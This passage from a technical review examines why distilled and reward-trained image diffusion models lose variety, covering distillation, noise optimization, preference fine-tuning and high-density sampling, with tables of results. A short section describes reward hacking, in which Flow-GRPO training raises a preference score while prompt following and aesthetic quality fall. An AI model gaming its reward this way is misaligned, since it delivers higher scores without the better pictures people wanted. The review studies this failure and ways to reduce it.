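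Some of the student's loss of variety comes from the guidance applied to its teacher. When Wu and colleagues trained students with DMD, they set the teacher's guidance scale to 3.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 8 for Stable Diffusion XL. Guidance had already narrowed the distribution that the students learned to imitate, so comparing a student with its guided teacher measures only the additional loss from distillation.

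### A discriminator that favors preferred pictures

The choice of discriminator can also shift a student toward pictures that people tend to prefer. *SenseFlow* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines DMD with a discriminator that uses DINOv2 and CLIP features. The discriminator's real examples were LAION pictures with an aesthetic score of at least 5. The researchers measured diversity on 23 prompts, with 16 pictures per prompt. Every model in the table takes four steps.

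| Student | CLIP distance | LPIPS | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL, DMD2 | 0.099 | 0.596 | 0.296 | 0.93 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, SenseFlow | 0.080 | 0.600 | 0.301 | 1.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.088 | 0.566 | 0.291 | 1.01 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, SenseFlow | 0.090 | 0.566 | 0.302 | 1.17 |

On Stable Diffusion XL, both preference scores rose while CLIP distance fell by 19%, a change Ge and colleagues call mild. LPIPS hardly changed. In their example of a teddy bear on a skateboard, SenseFlow's pictures were more often centered, while DMD2's had more side views. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, preference scores rose with no loss of variety on either measure. Because the baselines are other four-step students, the table does not show how much variety distillation itself removed.

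A separate test changed only the discriminator in DMD2. HPSv2 rose from 0.296 to 0.300, but the FID between the student's images and the teacher's worsened from 15.0 to 18.6. Ge and colleagues suggest that the new discriminator steers the student toward modes that its features favor, and they accept some loss of coverage in return.

### The first step fixes the composition

Gandikota and Bau looked for the point in sampling where variety disappears. At every step, they measured the DreamSim distance between the model's current estimate of the finished picture and the picture it finally produced. Stable Diffusion XL needed about 30% of its steps to settle the composition, while distilled models settled it in their first step.

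To test whether this first step causes the loss, they used the teacher for that step and a DMD student for the other three. They calculated FID on 30,000 COCO captions. To measure per-prompt diversity, they generated 100 images for each of five prompts and averaged the DreamSim distances.

| Sampling | Steps | FID | Inception Score | CLIP score | DreamSim distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
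| Teacher only | 50 | 12.74 | 24.7 | 31.8 | 0.337 | 9.22 |
| Student only | 4 | 15.52 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 0.264 | 0.64 |
| Teacher takes the first step | 4 | 10.79 | 26.1 | 32.1 | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Student skips its first step | 3 | 10.12 | 24.7 | 31.7 | not given | 0.53 |

Using the teacher for one step restored the lost variety and added almost no time, though both models have to be in memory. Average variety was higher than the teacher's, but the difference means little with only five prompts. The combination was more varied than the teacher for puppies, futuristic cities and Van Gogh art, and less varied for beaches and people.

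Guidance may explain part of that lead. Gandikota and Bau got the most variety when the teacher took its step with almost no guidance, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had found that guidance reduces variety most at high noise. The experiment therefore replaces both the student with the teacher and a step that imitates guided sampling with one that is nearly unguided.

Skipping the student's first step gave the lowest FID, which is further evidence that this step restricts the output. But the pictures were less coherent and had poorer fine detail than those from the combined method, so FID is a misleading measure of quality here.

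Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, repeated the test on a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with 100 prompts and ten pictures per prompt. When the teacher took over the part of the path that the student covers in its first step, the average DINOv3 distance rose from 0.214 to 0.312, and variety increased for 98 of the 100 prompts. Replacing only the first step gave 91% of the gain they could get by replacing further steps. The student's last three steps can therefore produce varied pictures from varied starting points, but its first step makes those starting points too similar.

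### Repairing the first step

Wu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues each used this finding to develop a training method that needs no teacher at sampling time. Wu and colleagues' method, DP-DMD, changes the distillation itself. It trains the student's first step to match the point that the teacher reaches from the same noise. It applies the DMD loss only to the later steps and prevents that loss from changing the first step's output.

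Tang and colleagues' method, ReSeed, instead corrects a student that has already been trained. It leaves the student's weights unchanged and adds constants to the network's internal signals during the first step only. These constants are trained on about 8,000 pairs of prompts and noise so that the first step ends close to where the teacher would be. The table compares versions of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with diversity measured as the average DINOv3 distance.

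| Model | Steps | Diversity | CLIP score | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, $w = 7$ | 28 | 0.269 | 0.353 | 0.290 | 5.33 | 32.2 |
| DMD student | 4 | 0.214 | 0.344 | 0.309 | 5.61 | 37.4 |
| DP-DMD student | 4 | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.281 | 5.20 | 43.3 |
| DMD student with ReSeed | 4 | 0.294 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 5.62 | 33.5 |

The ordinary DMD student is less varied than its teacher but scores higher on preference and attractiveness, so distillation improved more than speed. Some of the lost variety may have been necessary for the higher scores, but most of it was not, because the student with ReSeed keeps most of the gain in HPSv2.1 and is more varied than the teacher. According to the CLIP score, it follows prompts slightly less well than the ordinary student.

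DP-DMD also restored variety on this model, but it clearly worsened every other measure. It did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where it raised diversity from 0.236 to 0.325 and improved FID from 32.5 to 29.1, though HPSv2.1 fell from 0.304 to 0.292.

ReSeed adds only 72,192 constants to a model with about 2 billion parameters, and they are the same for every prompt and seed, so they cannot contain the missing pictures. The frozen network must already respond differently to different seeds once the constants shift its internal signals. On a SenseFlow student of FLUX.1-dev, the same method increased DINOv3 diversity by 48% and improved FID from 40.2 to 34.7.

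Other adapters also suggest that distillation leaves most of the teacher's knowledge in place. Gandikota and Bau trained LoRA adapters on Stable Diffusion XL that change a person's age or turn a picture into a watercolor, then attached them to four distilled versions of the model. The adapters worked without further training, with effects of roughly the same size.

*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses such adapters to add variety. To build a general set for the DMD student, the researchers took 8,000 COCO prompts, had a language model elaborate them, and generated pictures with the student. They found the 64 main directions in which the pictures' CLIP embeddings varied and trained one small adapter, or slider, for each. Switching on a few random sliders for each new picture gave these results on COCO.

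| Model | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 11.72 | 29.4 |
| DMD student | 15.52 | 28.9 |
| DMD student with random sliders | 12.12 | 29.1 |

The sliders removed most of the gap in FID, but the prompts used to find them came from the same collection as the FID test, and FID does not measure per-prompt diversity. A user study gives more direct evidence of that diversity. With sliders made for a single concept, people judged the slider pictures more diverse 72% of the time against the student without sliders and 65% of the time against Stable Diffusion XL. The extra variety comes from choosing sliders at random, so changing only the seed still produces pictures that are too similar.

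### Optimizing the starting noise

In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) left the distilled model unchanged and searched for starting noise that gives varied pictures. Their method works on four pictures at a time.

1. It draws four fields of random noise and generates a picture from each.
2. It scores the set for variety and, in some runs, each picture for quality.
3. It calculates how a small change to each noise value would affect these scores, and changes the noise accordingly.
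4. It repeats this up to 150 times. A penalty keeps the overall strength of the noise close to its normal value.

The prompts came from GenEval. The table also includes a search method that starts with 64 candidates and selects four varied pictures, and "pink" noise, which needs no search or optimization.

| Model | Starting noise | DreamSim distance | Vendi score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | Ordinary | 0.262 | 2.00 | 0.284 |
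| | Search among 64 | 0.336 | 2.77 | 0.273 |
| | Optimized | 0.457 | 4.00 | 0.292 |
| | Pink | 0.296 | 2.14 | 0.285 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Ordinary | 0.307 | 2.01 | 0.304 |
| | Search among 64 | 0.413 | 2.47 | 0.296 |
| | Optimized | 0.446 | 2.75 | 0.293 |
| | Pink | 0.362 | 2.21 | 0.297 |

Optimization doubled SDXL-Turbo's Vendi score to the maximum possible for four pictures and slightly raised its HPSv2 score. FLUX.1 schnell, a distilled model with over 10 billion parameters, gained less variety and lost some quality. Both models' weights stayed fixed, so distillation had not removed their ability to produce these pictures.

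The perfect Vendi score is less impressive than it looks, because the optimized measure is almost the same. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_4$ are the eigenvalues in the formula for the Vendi score, the method maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log(1+4\lambda_i)$$

This sum and the Vendi score both reach their maximum only when all four eigenvalues are 0.25, which means that the four DINOv2 embeddings are at right angles to one another. Photographs of dogs are normally somewhat similar, so four real ones would probably score below 4. The rise in DreamSim distance is better evidence of variety, since this run did not optimize it.

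The gain in HPSv2 has the same problem, because the objective for SDXL-Turbo included HPSv2. In another run, Harrington and colleagues used CLIPScore as the quality term instead. The Vendi score again reached 4.00, but the two quality scores that this run did not optimize fell slightly, HPSv2 from 0.263 to 0.261 and PickScore from 0.224 to 0.219.

Some objectives also made the pictures differ in useless ways. Maximizing DreamSim distance sometimes blurred one of the pictures, and maximizing the difference in colors favored plain backgrounds. Maximizing LPIPS raised the Vendi score only from 2.00 to 2.28.

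Participants in a user study noticed the added variety. The study used 80 prompts that each named one object, and participants chose the more varied of two grids of four pictures. The optimized sets beat those from ordinary noise on 89% of prompts for SDXL-Turbo, and on 85% and 90% for two other distilled models. They beat the search method's sets on 66% to 91% of prompts. Participants did not judge quality or whether the pictures matched the prompt.

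A more basic limit is that optimized noise is no longer a random sample. Suppose a one-pixel model returns −3 for one seed in a million and 3 for all others. Optimization could find the rare seed and produce a balanced set, but a user who tried a few ordinary seeds would almost certainly see only 3. The experiment therefore shows which pictures the model can make, but not how often it would make them.

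Optimization also uses up the time that distillation saved. One round takes 0.345 seconds with SDXL-Turbo, so 150 rounds take about 52 seconds for four pictures. Smaller gains take much less time. Six rounds starting from pink noise took about two seconds and gave more variety than the search method, which took 11 seconds.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling*, tested a method that avoids some of these problems. It keeps the strength of the noise exactly as drawn, changes only its broad patterns, and optimizes no quality score, though the resulting noise is still not an ordinary random sample. After four rounds, SDXL-Turbo's Vendi score had risen from 1.94 to 2.37 and HPSv2 was unchanged at 0.297. On the four-step version of FLUX.2 Klein 4B, the Vendi score rose from 1.73 to 2.59, but HPSv2 fell from 0.313 to 0.294. SDXL-Turbo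 therefore gained some variety with no measured loss of quality, while FLUX.2 Klein still showed a trade-off.

### Pink noise

Ordinary starting noise is "white", meaning it has equal power at all spatial frequencies, from broad light and dark areas to fine grain. Harrington and colleagues found that optimizing the noise mostly changed the lowest third of the frequencies. This fits the finding that the first step fixes the composition, because broad patterns in the noise can influence the layout.

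They therefore tried noise with stronger low frequencies from the start. Pink noise multiplies the amplitude at frequency $f$ by $f^{-\alpha/2}$ and then rescales the result to the usual overall strength. At their setting of $\alpha = 0.2$, a pattern ten times as broad gets about 1.6 times as much power. Higher values of $\alpha$ gave still more variety but caused patchy artifacts.

Pink noise increases diversity much less than optimization does, but it adds almost no computing time, and every seed is still a random draw. For SDXL-Turbo, DreamSim distance rose by 13% with no loss in HPSv2. For FLUX.1 schnell it rose by 18%, and HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.297.

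## Training on human preferences and aesthetic scores

After the main training, developers often train an image model further so that its pictures score well with a reward model. The reward can be an aesthetic score, a preference score such as PickScore, or a mix of several. This tends to make individual pictures more attractive, but pictures from the same prompt often become much more alike.

### How reward training works

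*Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) describes an early method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats sampling as a series of decisions. The sampler must add fresh noise at each step, so that the next image comes from a bell curve whose mean the network sets.

1. The model generates a batch of pictures, and the training code stores all the intermediate images.
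2. The reward model scores the finished pictures.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the steps behind each picture more probable, in proportion to the picture's score.
4. The model generates a new batch, and the process repeats.

DDPO uses only the score itself, so anything a computer can calculate from a picture can serve as the reward, even its file size.

Flow-GRPO adapts this approach to flow models. It adds noise to their sampling steps in a way that leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged, then generates a group of pictures for each prompt and compares them with one another. A picture with reward $R_i$ has the advantage

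$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. DanceGRPO is a similar method.

Dividing by the standard deviation means that small score differences still matter when a group's scores are close together. In a group with scores of 6.0, 5.8, 5.5 and 5.0, the advantages are 1.13, 0.60, −0.20 and −1.53. If a later group contains only scores of 6.0 and 5.8 in equal numbers, the advantages are 1 and −1. The same 0.2-point difference in score produces a difference in advantage almost four times as large.

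Reward-gradient methods such as DRaFT and ReFL work backward through the reward model and the sampler to calculate how each network weight affects the score. They take fewer training steps than trial and error but require a reward model with usable gradients.

### How a small lead in score can take over the output

Many developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If $p$ is the original model's distribution for a prompt, $q$ is the new one and $r(x)$ is the reward for picture $x$, training maximizes

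$$\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. To find the best $q$, define

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(x)$ and inserting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = q^*$. The ideal result is therefore the original distribution with each picture's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The tilted distribution that CFG targets has the same form, with $r(x) = \log p(c|x)$ and $\beta = 1/(w-1)$.

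*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) explains that a flow model's probabilities for finished pictures are unreliable, so in practice training penalizes drift along the whole sampling path instead.

Suppose a model draws a prompt in four styles equally often, and pictures in those styles score 6.0, 5.8, 5.5 and 5.0. The table shows the ideal result of training. The effective number of styles is the exponential of the entropy, as in the Vendi score.

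| $\beta$ | Share of each style | Effective number of styles | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 5.58 |
| 1 | 36%, 29%, 22%, 13% | 3.8 | 5.70 |
| 0.3 | 58%, 30%, 11%, 2% | 2.7 | 5.87 |
| 0.1 | 88%, 12%, 0.6%, 0.004% | 1.5 | 5.97 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the average score by only about 0.1, yet it removes almost half of the remaining variety.

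If these were preference scores, a lead of 0.2 would mean that 55% of people prefer the first style to the second. At $\beta = 1$, the model would draw the two styles in that same ratio, 55 to 45, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it would draw the first more than seven times as often as the second. A slight average preference would thus make the second style uncommon, even if the reward model measured people's taste correctly.

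Longer training has a similar effect to a weaker penalty. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, model training without a penalty by letting the share $w_k$ of each style grow according to its average reward $\bar r_k$:

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward over all styles. They conclude that only the best-scoring style survives in the end. The equation's solution multiplies each starting share by $e^{\bar r_k t}$ and rescales the shares to sum to one, so stopping at time $t$ gives the same shares as the ideal result with $\beta = 1/t$. In this simplified model, training for ten units of time without a penalty would also produce the last row of the table.

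### Learning directly from pairs of pictures

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It learns from pairs in which people preferred picture $x_w$ to picture $x_l$. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, derive it by reversing the formula for the ideal result, which gives $r(x) = \beta\log\big(q(x)/p(x)\big)$ plus a constant. Putting this into the formula for human choices cancels the constant and leaves the loss

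$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{q(x_w)}{p(x_w)} - \beta\log\frac{q(x_l)}{p(x_l)}\Big) \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

DPO therefore aims at the same kind of distribution as reward training, with a reward that people's choices imply.

The penalty in this derivation is a reverse KL divergence, which barely penalizes a model for dropping rare pictures. Sun and colleagues tested other divergences, including forward KL. In the four-style example at $\beta = 0.1$, a forward KL penalty would leave the lowest-scoring style with 2.4% of the output instead of 0.004%.

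Their experiment with a step-by-step version of DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed almost no such benefit. The average CLIP similarity between pictures rose from 0.805 to 0.845 with either reverse or forward KL, so CLIP distance fell by about a fifth. With the other divergences, similarity rose to between 0.837 and 0.845. LPIPS barely changed with reverse KL, from 0.297 to 0.291, and rose slightly with most of the others. Sun and colleagues suggest that the main subjects became less varied while details became more so. Changing the direction of the penalty is apparently not enough to keep subjects varied, at least at the strengths they used.

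### The same training with different rewards

Barceló and colleagues applied DDPO to a diffusion model that generates celebrity faces without prompts, so their results concern the variety of faces overall. In separate runs, they rewarded the model for high LAION aesthetic scores and for small image files. The table gives Vendi scores on CLIP embeddings of 2,142 pictures.

| Measure | Original | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
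|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score, after aesthetic training | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| Vendi score, after aesthetic training | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
| File size, after compression training | 17.26 | 5.30 | 8.40 | 5.20 |
| Vendi score, after compression training | 10.34 | 13.04 | 11.92 | 12.80 |

Training on the aesthetic score raised it by 0.44 points but removed more than half of the variety. Training on file size increased the Vendi score, although Barceló and colleagues warn that some of the added variety may lie outside the original range of pictures. The effect of reward training on variety therefore depends on whether the high-scoring pictures resemble one another.

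HRF and HRF-D are attempts to prevent this loss of diversity. When sampling started with a DDPO-trained model and switched to the original partway, the pictures changed little after the switch, so most of the training's effect came from the early steps. HRF therefore adds noise to a finished picture to return it to a chosen point in sampling, generates several continuations, and applies DDPO only to the steps after that point. HRF-D chooses the point automatically by weighing the gain in reward against the change to the picture.

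HRF kept 96% of the original Vendi score but achieved only 0.07 of DDPO's 0.44-point gain, so it hardly tested the trade-off. HRF-D is better evidence because it kept 93% of the Vendi score and about two thirds of the aesthetic gain.

### Preference mode collapse

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference mode collapse" for a model's convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring images. Reward models tend to favor certain styles, compositions and colors, as the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) notes, and training amplifies these preferences. Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench, a benchmark with 800 prompts for each of four kinds of sameness.

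- **Identity.** The prompts ask for portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities and features. A face-recognition network measures how similar the faces are.
- **Style.** The prompts name 27 styles of painting. The score estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated pictures come close to, relative to another set of real paintings.
- **Layout.** The prompts ask for a number of objects, such as three boats. The score measures how little the objects' positions overlap between pictures from the same prompt.
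- **Tone.** The prompts ask for different levels of brightness, contrast and saturation. The score adds up how much each varies.

Only the layout score measures per-prompt diversity. The other scores use different prompts, so a low score means the model has become less able to vary its pictures when the prompt changes.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, as the reward. SRPO is an existing reward-gradient method, and D2-Align is their own. GenEval measures alignment.

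| Model | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 | 0.623 |
| D2-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 | 0.636 |
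| DanceGRPO with D2-Align's reward | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 | 0.319 | 0.641 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety of every kind. Its style diversity score fell by three quarters. In the examples, both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO drew nearly the same face for prompts that described different people.

These losses came with signs of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without making pictures that people like more. Flow-GRPO followed prompts less well, and its LAION-style aesthetic score fell from 6.42 to 5.89. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two effects of training too hard on a reward, loss of recognizable content and loss of variety, and Flow-GRPO shows some of both here.

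Adding CLIPScore to the HPSv2.1 reward reduced the damage. When Chen and colleagues trained with both, again using Flow-GRPO for 300 steps, the style score was 0.133, compared with 0.044 for HPSv2.1 alone, and GenEval was 0.636, compared with 0.517. The HPSv2.1 score still rose to 0.343.

### How D2-Align corrects the reward

Like CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 compares a picture's embedding with the prompt's. Chen and colleagues noticed that it overrated smooth, glossy pictures, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered those scores. D2-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned vector $b$:

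1. It adds $b$ to the prompt's embedding $e$ and also subtracts it, then rescales both results to length 1. This gives $e_+$ and $e_-$.
2. It forms a corrected embedding, $\tilde e = e_- + 1.5\,(e_+ - e_-)$, which is roughly $e + 2b$ when $b$ is small.
3. With the image model frozen, it trains $b$ for 3,000 steps to raise the corrected score of that model's own pictures.
4. It then freezes $b$ and trains the image model for 20 steps to raise the corrected score.

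Chen and colleagues describe this as removing the reward model's bias. But step 3 also moves the corrected embedding toward pictures the original model already makes, so the method may work partly by rewarding resemblance to the original model, much as a drift penalty does.

In a test with 100 prompts, 20 raters chose D2-Align's picture as the best of five 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In a separate test of variety in tone, raters chose D2-Align 33.7% of the time, the original model 26.7% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

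Training length complicates the comparison. D2-Align and SRPO, which kept most kinds of variety, trained the image model for 20 steps, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained it for 300. The steps are not equivalent, because reward gradients carry more information than scores alone.

The last row of the table is a fairer test because it changes only DanceGRPO's reward. The corrected reward restored the lost variety and improved GenEval, but HPSv2.1 rose only from 0.310 to 0.319, compared with 0.361 for ordinary DanceGRPO. If the missing gain came from glossy pictures that people do not like, losing it does no harm. The higher aesthetic and ImageReward scores with the correction support this explanation, though Chen and colleagues' user studies did not include this version.

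### When other scorers also approve

A model can also lose variety while its pictures improve by most measures. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev using Flow-GRPO with PickScore as the reward, then generated 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts. The Vendi score on DINO embeddings fell from 5.14 to 2.82, but all five quality scores they did not use as the reward went up.

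This looks more like agreement on a popular style than reward hacking. The evidence is inconclusive because scorers trained on similar human choices can share the same mistakes. But correcting the reward model would not help if people do prefer that style on average. In the earlier example, a perfectly accurate reward model would still give the 45% of people who prefer the second style very few pictures in that style.

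Qwen-Image, whose developers used both DPO and reinforcement learning, scored 2.77 in the same test, about the same as FLUX.1-dev after Flow-GRPO. Preference training may therefore help explain why some recent models produce so little variety. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which Tan and colleagues list as trained with DPO, scored 6.78.

### Penalties and bonuses that protect variety

Reinforcement learning usually counters a loss of variety with a bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in a model's decisions. Tan and colleagues show that this fails here because training changes the mean of each sampling step but not the amount of noise, which is fixed in advance. The entropy of the steps therefore stays constant even if all the finished pictures become alike.

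They instead reward noise that changes what the picture shows. At each step, they decode the noisy image and the step's mean, compute an embedding of each, and add a bonus that grows with the squared distance between the embeddings. A variant, Perc-VC, reduces this bonus by the size of the change in the raw latent values. The two perceptual methods in the table use PickScore's embeddings, so the DINO-based Vendi score is a separate check.

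| Training | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.312 | 5.84 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.337 | 6.31 | 2.82 |
| With a drift penalty | 0.233 | 0.323 | 6.00 | 3.64 |
| With an ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 0.332 | 5.97 | 2.74 |
| With Perc-VC, weight 0.03 | 0.246 | 0.348 | 6.39 | 3.61 |
| With the perceptual bonus, weight 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.334 | 6.24 | 6.41 |

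The drift penalty restored about a third of the lost variety but erased more than half of the gain in PickScore. Perc-VC restored about as much variety with higher quality scores than plain Flow-GRPO. Much of the quality loss from the penalty was therefore avoidable. The perceptual bonus made the model more varied than the original and raised all three quality scores. A trade-off remains between the trained versions, since the most varied one has a lower PickScore than plain Flow-GRPO.

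Liu and colleagues explain why the standard KL penalty is inefficient. They generated pictures that shared some of their sampling steps and found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity. But the penalty divides the squared difference between the two models' steps by the noise variance, which is largest early in sampling. The penalty is therefore weakest when the composition takes shape and gets stricter as only details remain. Their method, DiverseGRPO, drops this division for the first four steps and removes the penalty from later ones.

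DiverseGRPO also rewards rare pictures. It clusters the pictures from one prompt by DreamSim distance and gives each picture a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, where $N$ is the number of pictures and $n_k$ is the size of the picture's cluster. If 14 of 16 pictures show an elephant facing the camera and two show it side-on, the square root is 1.07 for the common view and 2.83 for the rare one. Because the reward depends on the whole set, repeating a high-scoring picture is no longer the best strategy.

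On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, DiverseGRPO produced a DreamSim distance 14% to 19% higher than Flow-GRPO did, with equal or slightly better quality scores. The comparison used Flow-GRPO without a drift penalty, and DiverseGRPO's bonus relies on DreamSim. The results show that DiverseGRPO loses less variety than Flow-GRPO, but they don't show how much it still loses because they don't include the original models.

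Other studies reach different conclusions about the drawbacks of a drift penalty. *iADD* (2026) compared methods at equal reward and at equal diversity. The penalty reduced reward hacking, but the paper's own method did better without it. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) found that a moderate penalty on a FLUX.2 model reduced early reward hacking without lowering any of the final rewards. That model was trained on several rewards at once, which may have made any one of them harder to exploit.

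### Optimizing the noise instead of the model

Users can also raise a reward without retraining the model. In *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, Hwang and Sung (2026) ran FLUX.1 schnell in a single step and optimized the starting noise much as Harrington and colleagues did, but for the aesthetic score instead of variety. The 200 rounds of optimization took almost four minutes. To keep the noise realistic, they adjusted each update to it so that no spatial frequency could dominate.

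| Measure | Ordinary noise | Optimized noise |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (the reward) | 5.99 | 8.91 |
| PickScore | 0.219 | 0.220 |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.299 |
| Vendi score | 6.42 | 6.97 |
| Inception Score | 22.3 | 21.1 |

Noise optimization raised the aesthetic score far more than any of the training experiments did, with no clear loss of variety. One likely reason is that it optimizes each seed separately. Reward training can shift probability from a style that scores 5.5 to one that scores 6.0, whereas noise optimization starts from the picture each seed produces and raises its score. Pictures from different seeds could still become similar if the same change raised all their scores.

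*Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a method that does not need the reward's gradient. The Vendi score dipped slightly at first and then stopped falling. According to the paper, samples will probably stay varied only if the reward's influence is not too strong.

Hwang and Sung measured variety on 1,125 pictures pooled across prompts, so pictures from the same prompt may have become more alike without lowering the variety score. It is also unclear how much the pictures improved. Few museum works reach even 6.5 on the LAION predictor, so the pictures' average of 8.91 probably reflects the predictor's quirks more than exceptional beauty, and the other preference scores hardly moved. When they optimized PickScore on 1,000 prompts instead, HPSv2 rose from 0.286 to 0.315, but they tested diversity only for the aesthetic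 reward.

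## High-confidence sampling and the pull toward typical features

Preference and aesthetic scores come from separate reward models, while measures of certainty come from the image model itself. Some samplers and training methods favor images that score highly on these measures. Researchers call several of them "confidence", although they are different quantities.

Density is the probability a model assigns to a picture per unit of volume in the space of possible images. Token confidence is the probability a token-based model gives to a token it has just sampled. Recognition is $p(c|x)$, the probability a classifier would give to the prompt or category $c$ after seeing picture $x$.

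A plain gray picture has a very high density and easily predicted tokens, but no classifier would recognize a leopard in it. A sharp photograph of a leopard is easy to recognize but has a much lower density, because the fur contains many details that could have been different.

### The most probable picture is not a typical one

Television static shows that the picture with the highest density can be unlike a typical one. Suppose each of a picture's $d$ color values is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 (medium gray) and standard deviation 1. The log-density of picture $x$ is $-\|x\|^2/2$ plus a constant, so uniform gray has the highest density. But a picture's squared distance from gray is the sum of $d$ squared values, each with mean 1, so most pictures lie about $\sqrt{d}$ away from gray.

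| Values per picture | Typical distance from gray | Density of gray relative to a picture at that distance | Samples less than half as far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 times | 38% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 148 times | 0.9% |
| 100 | 10 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ times | about 1 in $10^{15}$ |

A picture near the center is more probable than any one picture further out, but there are so many more pictures further out that almost every sample comes from there. For random static, the center is a plain gray image. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so static of that size lies about 443 times the standard deviation of a single value away from gray, and practically never comes close to it.

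### What the densest images look like

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that steers toward high density.

1. It runs ordinary sampling down to a chosen noise level, the threshold.
2. From there, it uses the update rule of a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, but leaves out the fresh noise.

This method removes the fresh noise that Dhariwal and Nichol had only reduced in one of their temperature experiments. If the data follow a bell curve, it finds the most probable clean image behind the noisy one. For real images it is an approximation, because an exact search at 256 pixels would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation per step. Even so, when Karczewski and colleagues compared its output on CIFAR-10 with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, none of the ordinary samples had a higher density.

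High density thresholds produced blank images, moderate ones produced cartoon-like drawings, and low ones produced blurry pictures. The cartoon-like drawings appeared even though the models had learned from photographs, including faces and churches, and their training data contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1 behaved similarly, even with prompts that began "A photo of".

For a model of 256×256-pixel faces, the average negative log-density was 1.01 bits per color value for ordinary samples and −4.01 for high-density ones. Over all 196,608 values in an image, this difference means that the model assigns the high-density images about $2^{987{,}000}$ times the probability density of ordinary ones, yet ordinary sampling practically never produces them.

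The bell-curve case explains the blank and blurry results. If a component of the image normally varies with standard deviation $s$, and the threshold is at noise level $\sigma$, the high-density sampler keeps this share of its variation:

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

With a threshold of 1, a broad component with $s = 10$ keeps 99.5% of its variation, while fine texture with $s = 0.01$ keeps 1%, so the picture is blurry. With a threshold of 100, even the broad component keeps 10%, and the picture is nearly blank. Bell curves have no sharp edges, so this calculation can't account for the cartoons that appear at thresholds in between.

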